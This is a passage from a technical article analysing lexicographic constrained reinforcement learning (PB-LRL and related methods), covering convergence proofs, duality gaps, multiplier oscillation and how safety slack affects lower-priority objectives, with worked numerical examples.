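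With equal weights, gradient ascent would still reach one of the two equally good maxima. With λ_1 = 2, it can miss the global maximum. Without the constant, L_2 = K_2 + 2K_1 has its global maximum of −3.60 at x = −2.92 and a lower maximum of −7.10 at x = 2.60, where gradient ascent ends from any starting point above 1.32. The multiplier would eventually correct this, because x = 2.60 violates the constraint on K_1, which raises λ_1, and the lower maximum disappears once λ_1 exceeds about 2.64. But nothing in the proof implies that this happens in general.

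If all the objectives have the same discount factor, the invexity argument is unnecessary. For fixed multipliers, J_i + Σ_{j<i} λ_j J_j is the expected return of a single combined reward:

R = R_i + Σ_{j<i} λ_j R_j

Maximizing L_i is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the same states, actions and transitions. If the single-reward guarantee holds for every bounded reward, it also holds for R, provided the multipliers stay bounded and the critics can represent the combined values. This argument applies to both algorithms. LPPO becomes ordinary PPO on the combined reward, with its penalty multiplied by 1 + Σ_{j<i} λ_j.

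This repair does not work for objectives with different discount factors, which PB-LRL allows. If γ is 0.9 for safety and 0.99 for the task, the relative weight of safety is multiplied by 0.9/0.99 at each step, and after fifty steps it is below one per cent of its original value. The best action in a state can then depend on how long the run has lasted, and no single reward on the original states captures this. Adding the time to the state would help, but it would change the problem.

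The local version of the theorem depends less on invexity because it requires only a local maximum of L_i, and Borkar shows that, under suitable conditions, noisy gradient methods avoid unstable equilibria with probability one. The gap is therefore most serious for the global claim.

The phrase "has converged" raises a different problem. In the proof, the recorded values converge as the number of steps goes to infinity. A program has to fix k_1 after finitely many steps, and further training cannot then correct its error. If the program fixed k_1 only at true convergence, the constraint would never take effect, and only the growing ratio of β_1 to β_2 would enforce the priority. The theorem therefore describes an idealized version of PB-LRL and does not automatically apply to an implementation with a finite test.

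### What the theorem implies for LA2C and LPPO

Skalse and colleagues combine the theorem with existing results about A2C and PPO. Corollary 1 states that LA2C converges with probability one to a local lexicographic optimum, up to the error of its critics. It makes the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- Under every policy, the agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
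- The policy is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters.
- Each critic is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. The features are linearly independent, and no weighted sum of them equals 1 in every state.

The second assumption rules out irreversible outcomes, such as a robot falling down a flight of stairs and breaking, unless the model treats the next run as a continuation of the same process. The last assumption is natural for objectives that measure average reward per step, where a state's value is only defined up to a constant. If the features could produce a constant, the critic's weights would have no unique limit. Discounted values don't have this problem, but the corollary imposes the condition on them too. Read literally, the condition excludes a critic with a separate weight for every state, because setting all the weights to 1 gives every state the value 1.

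For discounted objectives, the proof also requires policy updates to give later steps less weight, since J measures return from the start of a run. Skalse and colleagues remark that the literature often ignores how the relevant state distribution depends on the discount factor.

A local optimum may also be a poor policy. If every small change to a cautious driving policy makes it less safe, training can stop there even though a very different route would be much safer. k_1 would then record the safety of the inferior policy, and the algorithm would improve the task reward subject to that lower standard.

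Corollary 2 is a stronger claim, that LPPO converges to a global lexicographic optimum, and it needs much more specific assumptions. The policy and the critics are two-layer neural networks whose initial weights are drawn from particular distributions. The critics estimate action values, which replace the advantages in PPO's objective, and they must be able to represent the true action values of every policy. The agent has finitely many actions and bounded rewards, its states form a closed and bounded set, and training samples follow the discounted distribution of states the policy visits. If the penalty coefficient κ is greater than 1, the remaining error is supposed to tend to zero as the networks become wider.

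Corollary 2 also assumes that every policy spreads its visits out. If one treats each state-action pair as a point in space, the probability of landing in a thin slab around any plane through the origin must shrink at least in proportion to the slab's thickness. This fails when there are finitely many states and the points have at least two dimensions. Some point then has positive probability, and a slab around a plane through that point and the origin keeps at least that probability however thin it becomes. Corollary 1 requires finitely many states, so apart from trivial cases no problem satisfies both corollaries. Grid worlds, for example, fall outside Corollary 2.

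The condition κ > 1 is also too weak for the bound in the proof. Skalse and colleagues adapt a 2019 result by Liu and co-authors, which bounds the expected gap between the best policy and a policy chosen at random from K rounds of training:

gap ≤ [log |A| + M Σ_k (1/κ_k² + e_k)] / [(1 − γ) Σ_k 1/κ_k]

Here |A| is the number of actions, κ_k is the penalty coefficient in round k, and e_k is an error that vanishes for very wide networks after enough training in each round. M is a positive constant that depends on the critic's initial values and on how far the policy's parameters may move. If κ is constant, then even with e_k = 0 the bound tends to M/(κ(1 − γ)) as K grows. For M = 2, κ = 2 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 100. Rewards between 0 and 1 can give a return of at most 100, so the bound holds trivially. The bound tends to zero if κ_k grows in proportion to √k, which makes the policy change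 less and less from one round to the next. Even then, the bound applies only to an average over rounds, and convergence of the final policy with probability one needs a further argument.

### How long convergence takes

Theorem 3 describes where training ends but not how many steps it needs. Finite-time results bound the error after k steps. For two timescales, *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) derives error bounds of order k^(−2/3) or smaller, depending on how the noise varies with the state and over time. At the k^(−2/3) rate, reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many steps.

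Some methods with several timescales achieve errors close to 1/k, so reducing the error tenfold would take only about ten times as many steps. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) attributes these rates to assumptions similar to strong monotonicity, and describes the general theory for multiple timescales as incomplete. Strong monotonicity implies a single equilibrium, so the second objective would have no effect. The assumption behind the fastest rates therefore fails in the problems PB-LRL is designed to solve.

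Two other papers are closer to PB-LRL in some respects. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses two-timescale methods that, like PB-LRL, project their parameters back into an allowed region and learn from the successive states of a Markov process. But PB-LRL needs five timescales even with two objectives. The proof in *Finite-time analysis of Multi-timescale Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (2026) uses the expected squared size of the gradient. A small gradient means training is near a stationary point, but that point may not be a lexicographic optimum.

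A more direct comparison comes from Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, who bound the regret of a value-based algorithm. Regret is the total reward the agent loses during learning compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. They study runs of H steps in which each reward lies between 0 and 1, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. After K runs, the regret on objective i is at most of the order

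(1 + σ + … + σ^(i−1)) × dH²√K

up to logarithmic factors. Xue and colleagues write λ for σ, which is unrelated to the Lagrange multipliers. It limits how much a lower-priority objective can gain for each unit that a more important one loses. In the three-action example, moving from a to b gains 5 points of task reward for half a point of safety, and moving to c gains 9 for 6, so σ must be at least 10.

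The average regret per run falls in proportion to 1/√K. With d = 10 and H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the first objective is 1 per run after a million runs, out of a possible 10. For the second objective, the factor 1 + σ is 11, so reaching the same bound takes 121 times as many runs as for the first. For the third, the factor is 111, so it takes more than 12,000 times as many as for the first. These are upper limits, so actual learning could be much faster. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Trade-offs*, obtain a regret of about d√T after T decisions when each run has a single decision.

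Xue and colleagues' algorithm tries actions whose values are still uncertain, then filters actions by priority, as earlier value-based methods do. The filtering tolerance shrinks as the estimates become more accurate, and is larger for lower-priority objectives, by a factor of 21 for the second objective when σ = 10. PB-LRL's slack, by contrast, shrinks on a fixed schedule whether or not the estimates have improved. But Xue and colleagues' algorithm needs σ, the steepness of the trade-offs, as an input, and a designer may not know it before training.

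The regret bound also assumes that the rewards and transitions are linear. If a linear model only approximates them to within an error ε, the bound for objective i gains a term of (1 + σ + … + σ^(i−1)) × εdH²K. This term grows in proportion to the number of runs K, so the bound on average regret per run no longer falls to zero. In the example with d = 10 and H = 10, an error of 0.001 adds 1 per run for the first objective and 11 for the second, and 11 is more than the total reward available in a run.

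## When the multipliers recover the right policy

In the proof of Theorem 3, each subproblem ends at a saddle point of the Lagrangian, which solves the constrained problem. But the algorithm finds its policy through the multipliers, and the correct multipliers do not always determine the correct policy.

### Saddle points and the duality gap

Suppose the three-action example has a slack of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Safety must then be at least 9.7, which rules out always taking b. The best policy takes a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6. Its safety is exactly 9.7 and its task reward is 4. The Lagrangian of this subproblem is:

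L(π, λ) = J_2(π) + λ (J_1(π) − 9.7)

Its saddle point, where the policy maximizes L and the multiplier minimizes it, is the 40/60 mixture with λ = 10. The mixture meets the limit exactly, so its L is 4 for every value of λ. At λ = 10, L is also 4 for a and b, but −47 for c.

The problem can also be approached from the side of the multiplier. Let the dual function d(λ) be the highest L that any policy reaches at λ. A policy that meets the constraint has an L at least as high as its task reward, so d(λ) is never below the best value of the constrained problem. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of d and that best value. In the example:

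d(λ) = max(1 + 0.3λ, 6 − 0.2λ, 10 − 5.7λ)

The three terms correspond to actions a, b and c. The dual function is lowest at λ = 10, where it equals 4, so the gap is zero. This depends on the agent being able to choose randomly between actions. With only deterministic policies, its best choice within the limit would be a, with a task reward of 1. The dual function would stay the same, so the gap would be 3.

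Slater's condition, that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare, also limits the multiplier. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the bound for one constraint in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. If a policy meets the constraint by a margin of ξ, the optimal multiplier is at most the difference in task reward between the optimum and that policy, divided by ξ. Action a has a margin of 0.3 and earns 3 points less than the optimum, so the bound is 3/0.3 = 10, which equals the correct multiplier.

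### Why the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap is zero even though expected reward is not concave in the policy. The proof assumes that the rewards are bounded, Slater's condition holds and the agent may use any policy.

Their proof describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of discounted time the agent spends on each state-action pair. Every objective is a weighted sum of these shares, and the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex set. For any two policies, there is therefore a third whose objectives all lie the same chosen fraction of the way between theirs. The best attainable task reward is thus a concave function of the limits, so the gap is zero by a standard theorem.

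In each state, the third policy averages the other two policies' action probabilities, weighted by how often each policy visits that state. If one visits a state nine times as often as the other, its probabilities there count nine times as much.

This argument works only with a single discount factor. PB-LRL allows each objective its own discount factor, and therefore its own occupancy measure. A policy that averages the measures for one discount factor may not do so for another, so the result does not carry over automatically. The result can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain and values are computed for the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, which vanishes when the upper and lower bounds on the uncertain probability are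 equal.

### The bound for parametrized policies

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Suppose that for every policy some parameter setting comes within ε of it, where ε is the largest total difference between the action probabilities in any state. Paternain and colleagues state that the lowest value of the dual function then falls short of the true optimum by at most:

(B_0 + ‖λ_ε‖ B) ε / (1 − γ)

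B_0 bounds the size of the task reward, and B bounds the size of the constrained rewards. ‖λ_ε‖ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a stricter problem, in which every limit is raised by Bε/(1 − γ). PB-LRL's proof uses a version of this expression for the error due to the policy network.

The example has one decision, so γ has no effect and both bounds are 10. With ε = 0.01, the stricter limit is 9.8 and the multiplier is still 10. The bound is (10 + 10 × 10) × 0.01 = 1.1, of which the multiplier accounts for 1. The network's inaccuracy therefore adds more to the bound when meeting the constraint requires a larger sacrifice in the objective.

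For long tasks the printed bound is too small. Suppose γ = 0.99, no constraint matters, and an agent earns 1 per step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards. A perfect policy earns 100. If the network cannot get the probability of a mistake below 0.0005 per step, ε is 0.001 and the best return is about 95, but the bound on the loss is only 0.1. The formula seems to lack a second factor of 1/(1 − γ), which would raise the bound to 10. Skalse and colleagues omit even the first factor from the task-reward term. Neither omission changes how the bound depends on the multipliers.

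### A tie at the correct multiplier

A zero gap is a statement about values. It guarantees that the lowest point of d is 4, but the agent needs a policy, and it gets one by maximizing L at the current multiplier. The table gives task reward plus λ times safety, which ranks policies in the same order as L:

| Multiplier | a | b | c | 40/60 mixture of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 91 | 91.5 | 46 | 91.3 |
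| 10 | 101 | 101 | 50 | 101 |
| 11 | 111 | 110.5 | 54 | 110.7 |

When the multiplier is just below 10, the best policy is b, which is 0.2 points too unsafe. Above 10, the best policy is a, which earns 3 points less on the task than the optimum. No multiplier makes the mixture the only best policy, since even at exactly 10 it ties with a, b and every other mixture of the two.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) explains why such ties are common. With the multiplier fixed, maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which always has a deterministic solution, but constrained problems often have only random ones. The optimal policies of the constrained problem always maximize L at the correct multiplier, so in these cases a random solution must tie with a deterministic policy. Treating a constrained problem as an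 ordinary one with the right multiplier plugged in is a mistake that Ding and colleagues call the "scalarization fallacy".

In the example of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and it should spend as much time as possible at the base subject to that. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. The correct multipliers are both 1, but with these multipliers a step is worth the same everywhere, so every policy ties, including one that never leaves the first region.

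In the three-action example, the multiplier identifies the policy when the slack is 0.5, but a change of 0.2 in the slack is enough to prevent this. At 0.5, many multipliers below 10 select b alone, and the multiplier stops moving because b meets the limit of 9.5 exactly.

### How the policy swings

Suppose the slack is 0.3 again and λ_1 is the only weight on safety, as it is when the algorithm trains on the objectives in turn. Let λ_1 start at 9.9. The policy updates quickly and moves to b, where safety is 0.2 below the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.2η per step. Once the multiplier passes 10, the policy moves to a, where safety is 0.3 above the limit, and the multiplier falls by 0.3η per step until the policy returns to b.

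Because the multiplier rises more slowly than it falls, the policy spends 60 per cent of its time at b and 40 per cent at a. Average safety is 9.7 and average task reward is 4, the same as under the optimal policy. But if training stops at an arbitrary moment, the result will most likely be one of the two wrong policies.

This exposes another gap in the proof of Theorem 3, which pairs the limit of the multipliers with the policy's best response to that limit. In the example, the multiplier approaches 10 as η shrinks, but the best response to 10 is not unique. The pair (a, 10) is not a saddle point, because lowering the multiplier with the policy fixed at a would lower L.

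Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the swings when they trained on the task with two regions, updating the policy and the multipliers together. The multiplier for the first region passed 1 after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000 because it first had to relearn how to stay in that region. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, so the temporary violation was larger than if the policy had switched immediately.

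### Averages and the last policy

Most guarantees for primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the multipliers together, apply to a mixture policy. A mixture policy picks one of the past policies at random and follows it. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this requires storing every policy and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw. In the example, 60 per cent of the draws give b, and an agent that draws b and keeps it violates the safety constraint permanently.

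Averaging the policies' parameters can give a different result from mixing the policies themselves. Suppose a softmax policy has a single parameter z, the difference between its scores for a and b, and swings between z = 10 (nearly always a) and z = −10 (nearly always b). With weights 0.4 and 0.6, the average z is −2. The policy with that parameter takes a with probability 0.12, not 0.4, and has a safety of 9.56.

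The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not guarantee a good last policy either, because it bounds only the dual function at the last multiplier. They tested the theory in a grid world where the shortest route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99 per cent probability. The measured gap shrank almost to zero when they maximized L exactly, and more slowly when they took one policy gradient step at a time. In both cases the agent learned to take the safe bridge. But this is an easy test of the last policy, because always taking the safe bridge meets the constraint and earns only slightly less reward than crossing the unsafe one in 1 per cent of runs.

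Ding and colleagues add that asymptotic guarantees do not limit oscillation in a finite training run. For a safety constraint, the useful result is last-iterate convergence, which guarantees that the final policy itself is close to optimal.

### Making the last policy converge

One remedy is to break the tie by rewarding randomness, adding h times the policy's entropy to L for some small h > 0. The best policy is then unique for each multiplier and changes smoothly with it. With h = 0.1, the agent takes a and b equally often at λ = 10 and reaches the correct 40/60 mixture at about λ = 9.92. A smaller h generally distorts the problem less but makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier, so the multiplier must change more slowly. LPPO's penalty does not reward randomness, because it only pulls the policy towards its previous version, which may always take a or always take b.

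Ding and colleagues combine entropy with a second term, μλ²/2, which damps the multiplier. The damping moves the saddle point, where safety now falls short of the limit by μλ. With μ = 0.001 and a multiplier near 10, safety is 9.69 instead of 9.7. Making the limit slightly stricter in advance can offset this shortfall. Their method updates the policy and the multiplier at the same constant rate. They also analyse an optimistic method, which has no entropy term and counteracts the circling by extrapolating from earlier gradients.

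Lu and colleagues use the same two regularizing terms with a natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. The basic algorithm nearly solves the problem for the current multiplier before each multiplier step. They show that a single policy step between multiplier steps is enough, because a small change in the multiplier changes the best policy only slightly. A short extra round of training at the end recovers the policy from the final multiplier. On a constrained problem with two actions, an earlier primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs converged to the optimum without violating the constraint.

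The rates below count gradient evaluations for an error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a separate parameter for every state and action:

| Method | Evaluations | Cost of a tenfold smaller error | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 times as many | Starting states cover every state |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log(1/ε) | A fixed number more | Same, and the constants may be unbounded |
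| Lu and colleagues, nearly solving each problem | 1/ε² | 100 times as many | Slater's condition |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 times as many | Slater's condition |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step from an accurate start | 1/ε^3.5 | About 3,200 times as many | Same, with the first problem solved accurately |

Ding and colleagues also need Slater's condition for their methods. They prove their results for one constraint but say that the results extend to several. Lu and colleagues extend the 1/ε^3.5 rate to softmax policies whose logits are linear in given features, if the features are expressive enough. None of these guarantees covers deep networks.

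All the limits in these results are fixed, so the results apply to a PB-LRL subproblem only after the algorithm has fixed the recorded values, and only if the slack stays constant. They do not cover solving several subproblems at once.

### Putting the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the swings part of the agent's behaviour. Their policy takes the multipliers as input alongside the state. During training, the algorithm samples many multiplier values and learns the policy that maximises the combined reward for each. After training, the agent keeps updating the multipliers from the rewards it receives, and these updates switch it from one behaviour to another.

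If the three-action choice is repeated, the multiplier λ tracks the agent's accumulated safety shortfall. The agent takes b while λ is below 10 and a while it is above. Three choices of b raise λ by a total of 0.6η and two choices of a lower it by the same amount, so in the long run the agent takes b 60 per cent of the time and a 40 per cent.

The theorem behind the method assumes that some policy meets every constraint with a margin, that no single reward differs from its limit by more than B, and that the rewards in each period between multiplier updates are an unbiased sample of the policy's average. It also assumes that training has found the best policy for every multiplier. Under these assumptions, the long-run average rewards satisfy the constraints with probability one, and the average task reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. In the example, B is 5.7 because of c, so with η = 0.01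 the average task reward is at most 0.16 points below the optimum.

The guarantee applies to the average over a single infinite run, and early behaviour can be much worse. The published algorithm starts with the multiplier at zero. With η = 0.01, the agent would take c 13 times and then b more than 4,600 times before the multiplier reached 10, and would be below the safety limit throughout. Starting with a higher multiplier avoids most of this. The agent can also offset later violations by first being safer than necessary, although the multiplier's lower limit of zero restricts how much.

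In a larger test, the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions of a square. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran the trained policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements.

More recent work keeps the idea but changes the reward. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses the extra state to track the constraint's running total. At each step, it adjusts the reward by the change in a function of that total, and this adjustment is bounded. An earlier design by Sootla and co-authors sets the reward to minus infinity once the total crosses its limit, to satisfy the constraint in almost every run. The bounded version gives up that aim in exchange for provable limits on regret and total violation.

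### When the slack shrinks to zero

PB-LRL's slack shrinks during training, and without slack the three-action problem no longer needs a random policy. The optimum is a, and any multiplier above 10 selects it. While some slack τ remains, the policy can still swing to b, but only for a fraction 2τ of the time. Each swing still lowers safety by half a point, but swings become rarer as τ shrinks. The learning rates ensure that the swings die out. Both τ and η_2 shrink faster than β_2, whose squares have a finite sum, so the slack can lower the multiplier by only a finite total amount during training.

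The general bound on the multiplier grows as the slack shrinks. The recorded policy guarantees a margin of τ, so if we know only that task rewards lie between 0 and 10, the multiplier could be as large as 10/τ. That is about 33 for a slack of 0.3 and 10,000 for a slack of 0.001. The interval in which Lu and colleagues keep their multipliers widens in the same way, which increases the constants hidden in their rates.

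However, the correct multiplier in the example stays at 10. A slack of 0.001 allows a gain of only 0.01 in task reward, so the ratio is still 10. The multipliers also remain bounded in any problem with finitely many states and actions and a common discount factor. In such problems, the attainable combinations of objectives form a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners, so the trade-offs between objectives have finitely many slopes, which the multipliers measure.

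With continuous actions, the correct multiplier can grow without bound as the slack shrinks. Suppose the agent chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, with a task reward of x and a safety reward of 10 − x². A slack of τ allows a speed of √τ, and the correct multiplier is 1/(2√τ), which is 5 for a slack of 0.01 and 50 for a slack of 0.0001. Each multiplier makes a single speed optimal, so there is no tie, but no finite multiplier makes that speed zero. If τ = 0.5/t, the multiplier should be about 700 after a million steps. If it starts at zero with a learning rate of η_2 = 1/t, it cannot have passed 15 by then, because the learning rates add up to about 14.4 and safety never falls short by more than 1, so the separate β_1 term would have to enforce the priority.

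The bound for parametrized policies also becomes uninformative as the slack approaches zero. With ε = 0.01, the bound uses a stricter version of the example, in which the safety limit is 0.1 higher. Once the slack is below 0.1, the raised limit exceeds 10, so no policy can meet it, ‖λ_ε‖ is infinite, and the bound holds trivially. PB-LRL's slack eventually shrinks enough for this to happen with any network that has some approximation error.

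### Inherited local optima

All of these results assume that training finds the best or nearly the best policy for a given multiplier. Paternain and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, with an error δ that adds directly to the final error. A poor local optimum makes δ large. Skalse and colleagues apply the bound on the gap to local optima as well as global ones, but the zero-gap proof averages the occupancy measures of two policies, and the average of two policies from a small neighbourhood in parameter space need not belong to that neighbourhood.

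In a lexicographic method, a training failure on one objective also affects the objectives ranked below it. Suppose training on safety gets stuck at 7 when 10 is attainable. With a slack of 0.3, the minimum safety reward is then 6.7 instead of 9.7. If the policy is free to move in the second stage, its best choice within this limit is to take b 49 per cent of the time and c otherwise, with a task reward of 8.04. The multiplier settles near 0.73, and every constraint appears to hold.

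The algorithm then records 8.04 for the task, so training on a third objective has to keep the task reward above 7.74. The policy that should have been selected, with a safety of 9.7 and a task reward of 4, now violates this constraint. Even if training on the third objective reached that policy, the task multiplier would push it away again. The constraints in a subproblem have no order of priority, so a task value recorded under a poor safety standard can block a return to a better one.

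The local version of Theorem 3 permits this. Training on the objectives in turn at least allows a check, since one can run the first stage from several starting points and keep the safest policy before recording k_1. An implementation could also raise k_1 whenever a later policy is safer, although noisy estimates would then push the recorded value too high.

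## How the size of the slack changes the result

Slack on safety lets a policy trade safety for task reward. The first few tenths of a point of slack can raise task reward far more than later ones, and slack can improve or worsen results on objectives further down the order.

### The price of slack

In the three-action example, a is the safest action, b is half a point less safe but much better for the task, and c is unsafe but best for the task. As the safety slack s grows, the best policy moves from a to b and then from b to c:

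| Slack | Best policy | Safety | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 10 | 1 |
| 0.25 | a and b equally often | 9.75 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | b | 9.5 | 6 |
| 1 | b 10 times in 11, otherwise c | 9 | 6.36 |
| 6 | c | 4 | 10 |

Up to s = 0.5, the best task reward is 1 + 10s, because moving from a to b gains 5 points of task reward and loses half a point of safety. Between s = 0.5 and s = 6, it rises by about 0.73 per unit of slack, because moving from b to c gains 4 points of task reward and loses 5.5 points of safety. From s = 6 onwards, the policy always takes c, so more slack has no effect.

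The slope of this curve is the price of slack, and it equals the correct Lagrange multiplier, which is 10 on the first stretch and 0.73 on the second. At the corner, where s = 0.5, every multiplier between the two is correct. The multiplier also limits the effect of larger changes. Let V(s) be the best task reward with slack s, and λ the correct multiplier at s. No policy has a higher J_2 + λJ_1 than the current optimum, so each extra unit of safety that a policy gives up can add at most λ to the task reward:

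V(s′) ≤ V(s) + λ(s′ − s)

At s = 0.25, the task reward is 3.5 and the multiplier is 10. Raising the slack to 1 can therefore add at most 7.5 points, and it actually adds 2.86. The inequality also holds for a smaller slack, so cutting s to 0.15 lowers the task reward by at least 1 point. A designer can use the multiplier from a finished run to estimate the effect of a small change in slack without training again. If the multiplier oscillates around its correct value, its long-run average gives a better estimate than its last value. With PB-LRL's combined update, the relevant number is β_1/β_2 + λ_1, the total weight of safety relative to the task.

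Whenever the Lagrange multiplier is above zero, the best policy uses all the slack. With a slack of 0.5, the designer should therefore expect to lose 0.5 points of safety, and it would be a mistake to set a generous slack in the hope that training will rarely need it. Average safety can also hide how the policy uses the slack. Raising the slack from 0.5 to 1 lowers average safety by only another half point, but the policy now takes c, which has a safety of 4, once in every 11 decisions.

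*Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) gives an even simpler case, in which an agent minimizes two costs while reaching a goal. One route has a first cost of 0 and a second cost of 1, and the other has a first cost of 1 and a second cost of 0. With a slack of 0.3 on the first cost, the best policy takes the second route with probability 0.3. This raises the expected first cost to 0.3, the most the slack allows, and lowers the expected second cost from 1 to 0.7. A policy that cannot randomize has to take the first route, so its second cost stays at 1.

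Without randomization, the best task reward in the three-action example changes in steps. It is 1 for any slack below 0.5, 6 for slack from 0.5 up to 6, and 10 after that. A small change in slack therefore has a large effect if it crosses 0.5 or 6, and no effect otherwise. Miura and colleagues note that deterministic policies can still be useful when people need to interpret them, although finding the best one is NP-hard.

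PB-LRL's combined update can leave slack unused because it gives safety a separate weight. If the ratio β_1/β_2 stayed at 2, the policy would move from a to b, where the second objective gains 10 per unit of safety lost, but not from b towards c, where it gains 0.73. A slack of 5 would then produce the same policy as a slack of 0.5.

### More slack can hurt a third objective

Suppose the example has a third objective, comfort, ranked below the task. Action a has a comfort reward of 5, while b and c have 0. The task has no slack of its own.

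With no safety slack, the agent always takes a, and comfort is 5. As the slack s increases from 0 to 0.5, the agent takes b with probability 2s, so comfort is 5 − 10s and falls to 0. Relaxing safety, the most important objective, improves the second objective but lowers comfort, the third.

This happens because slack on safety does not relax the constraints on comfort. The larger set of acceptable policies contains one with a task reward of 6, so the next stage requires a task reward of 6 instead of 1. This excludes always taking a, the only policy that met the old requirements. The size of the slack does not limit the loss of comfort. If a's comfort reward were 5,000, the same half point of safety slack would reduce comfort by 5,000 points.

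Slack on the task recovers some of the comfort, but slowly. With a safety slack of 0.5 and a task slack of 0.5, the best policy takes action a about 10.8 per cent of the time, b 88.2 per cent and c 1 per cent, which gives a comfort of only 0.54. Recovering half the original comfort, 2.5, would require a task slack of about 2.3.

The same increase in safety slack would instead raise comfort from 0 to 5 if b had the comfort reward of 5 and a had none. A designer who changes the slack on one objective therefore needs to measure every lower-priority objective, because an improvement in the next one doesn't show how the rest will change.

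Skalse and colleagues find the same limit for their value-based algorithms. For any tolerance τ, they prove that the first two objectives each end at most τ/(1 − γ) below their values under a lexicographically optimal policy. They explain that this bound cannot extend to a third objective without further assumptions. A larger tolerance leaves the estimates for the first objective accurate and allows more actions when maximizing the second, so the second objective's value should rise or stay the same. But the chosen action may be one that strict priority would have ruled out, and its value under the third objective can be anything.

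When the slack applies to the whole return, the corresponding bounds follow from the nested sets. The first objective loses at most ε_1. The best attainable value of the second objective cannot fall as ε_1 grows, so the second objective ends at most ε_2 below its value under strict priority. The comfort example shows that no general bound exists for the third objective.

### Slack per decision and slack on the whole return

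A tolerance per decision and a slack on the whole return can have the same numerical value and very different effects. The conversion factor is 1/(1 − γ), so a tolerance of τ per decision can cost up to τ/(1 − γ) in total. Skalse and colleagues give a very small example that reaches this limit. There is one state and two actions, and both actions lead back to the same state. The first pays τ and the second pays nothing. Each choice of the second action is exactly τ worse than the first, so always choosing it loses the full τ/(1 − γ). (In the sum of discounted losses, their printed proof puts the power γ^n on every one of the n terms, which would make the sum tend to zero. The exponent should count the steps.)

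The factor depends strongly on γ:

| γ | Largest total loss from 0.5 per decision | Tolerance per decision that keeps the total within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 0.0005 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 to make the agent more far-sighted also multiplies the permitted safety loss by ten, unless the designer lowers the tolerance to compensate.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is too pessimistic for short runs. If every run ends after 20 decisions and γ = 0.99, the factor is 18.2 instead of 100, and a tolerance of 0.027 per decision keeps the total within 0.5. That is more than five times the allowance of (1 − γ)δ that Wray and colleagues use. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, slacks that preserve Wray and colleagues' guarantee are generally too tight to express what a user wants, but earlier work found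 the algorithm can still be useful with larger slacks.

Slack on the whole return avoids this problem, but discounting allows larger losses at later steps. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.5, a single loss of 0.5 uses up the slack at the first step, but it takes a loss of about 1.4 at step 100 and about 76 at step 500. If an unsafe act benefits the second objective equally at any step, and that objective has a discount factor closer to 1, the best policy will postpone the act. A tolerance per decision does not reward delay, because it measures each loss from the state where it happens. For a safety objective whose late failures matter as much as early ones, the designer should choose a discount factor close to 1, or limit the loss at each decision as well as the total.

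### Constant, shrinking and proportional slack

Of the usual choices, only a constant slack lets the designer directly set a fixed amount of a higher-priority objective to trade for lower-priority ones. If the slack is 0.5 points of safety, the final policy should give up at most 0.5 points, provided that training has found the true maximum for safety.

As the slack shrinks during training, the best policy moves back along the trade-off curve. In the example, it starts at b and ends at a, where the task reward is 1. PB-LRL's convergence proof uses a shrinking slack, so *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* classes PB-LRL as a method for strict lexicographic order.

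How fast the tolerance should shrink depends on the type of algorithm. For value-based learning, Skalse and colleagues recommend letting the tolerance approach zero very slowly. If it shrinks faster than the errors in the value estimates, the learner can keep discarding one of two equally safe actions because of a small error, even when that action is much better for the task. They suggest that the tolerance could instead depend on how fast the estimates are changing, but did not investigate this.

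PB-LRL instead requires a slack that shrinks faster than all the policy's learning rates and eventually becomes smaller than the sampling error in the recorded value. A practical compromise is to let the slack shrink to a small positive floor. With a floor of 0.05, the final policy in the example would lose at most 0.05 points of safety and have a task reward of 1.5.

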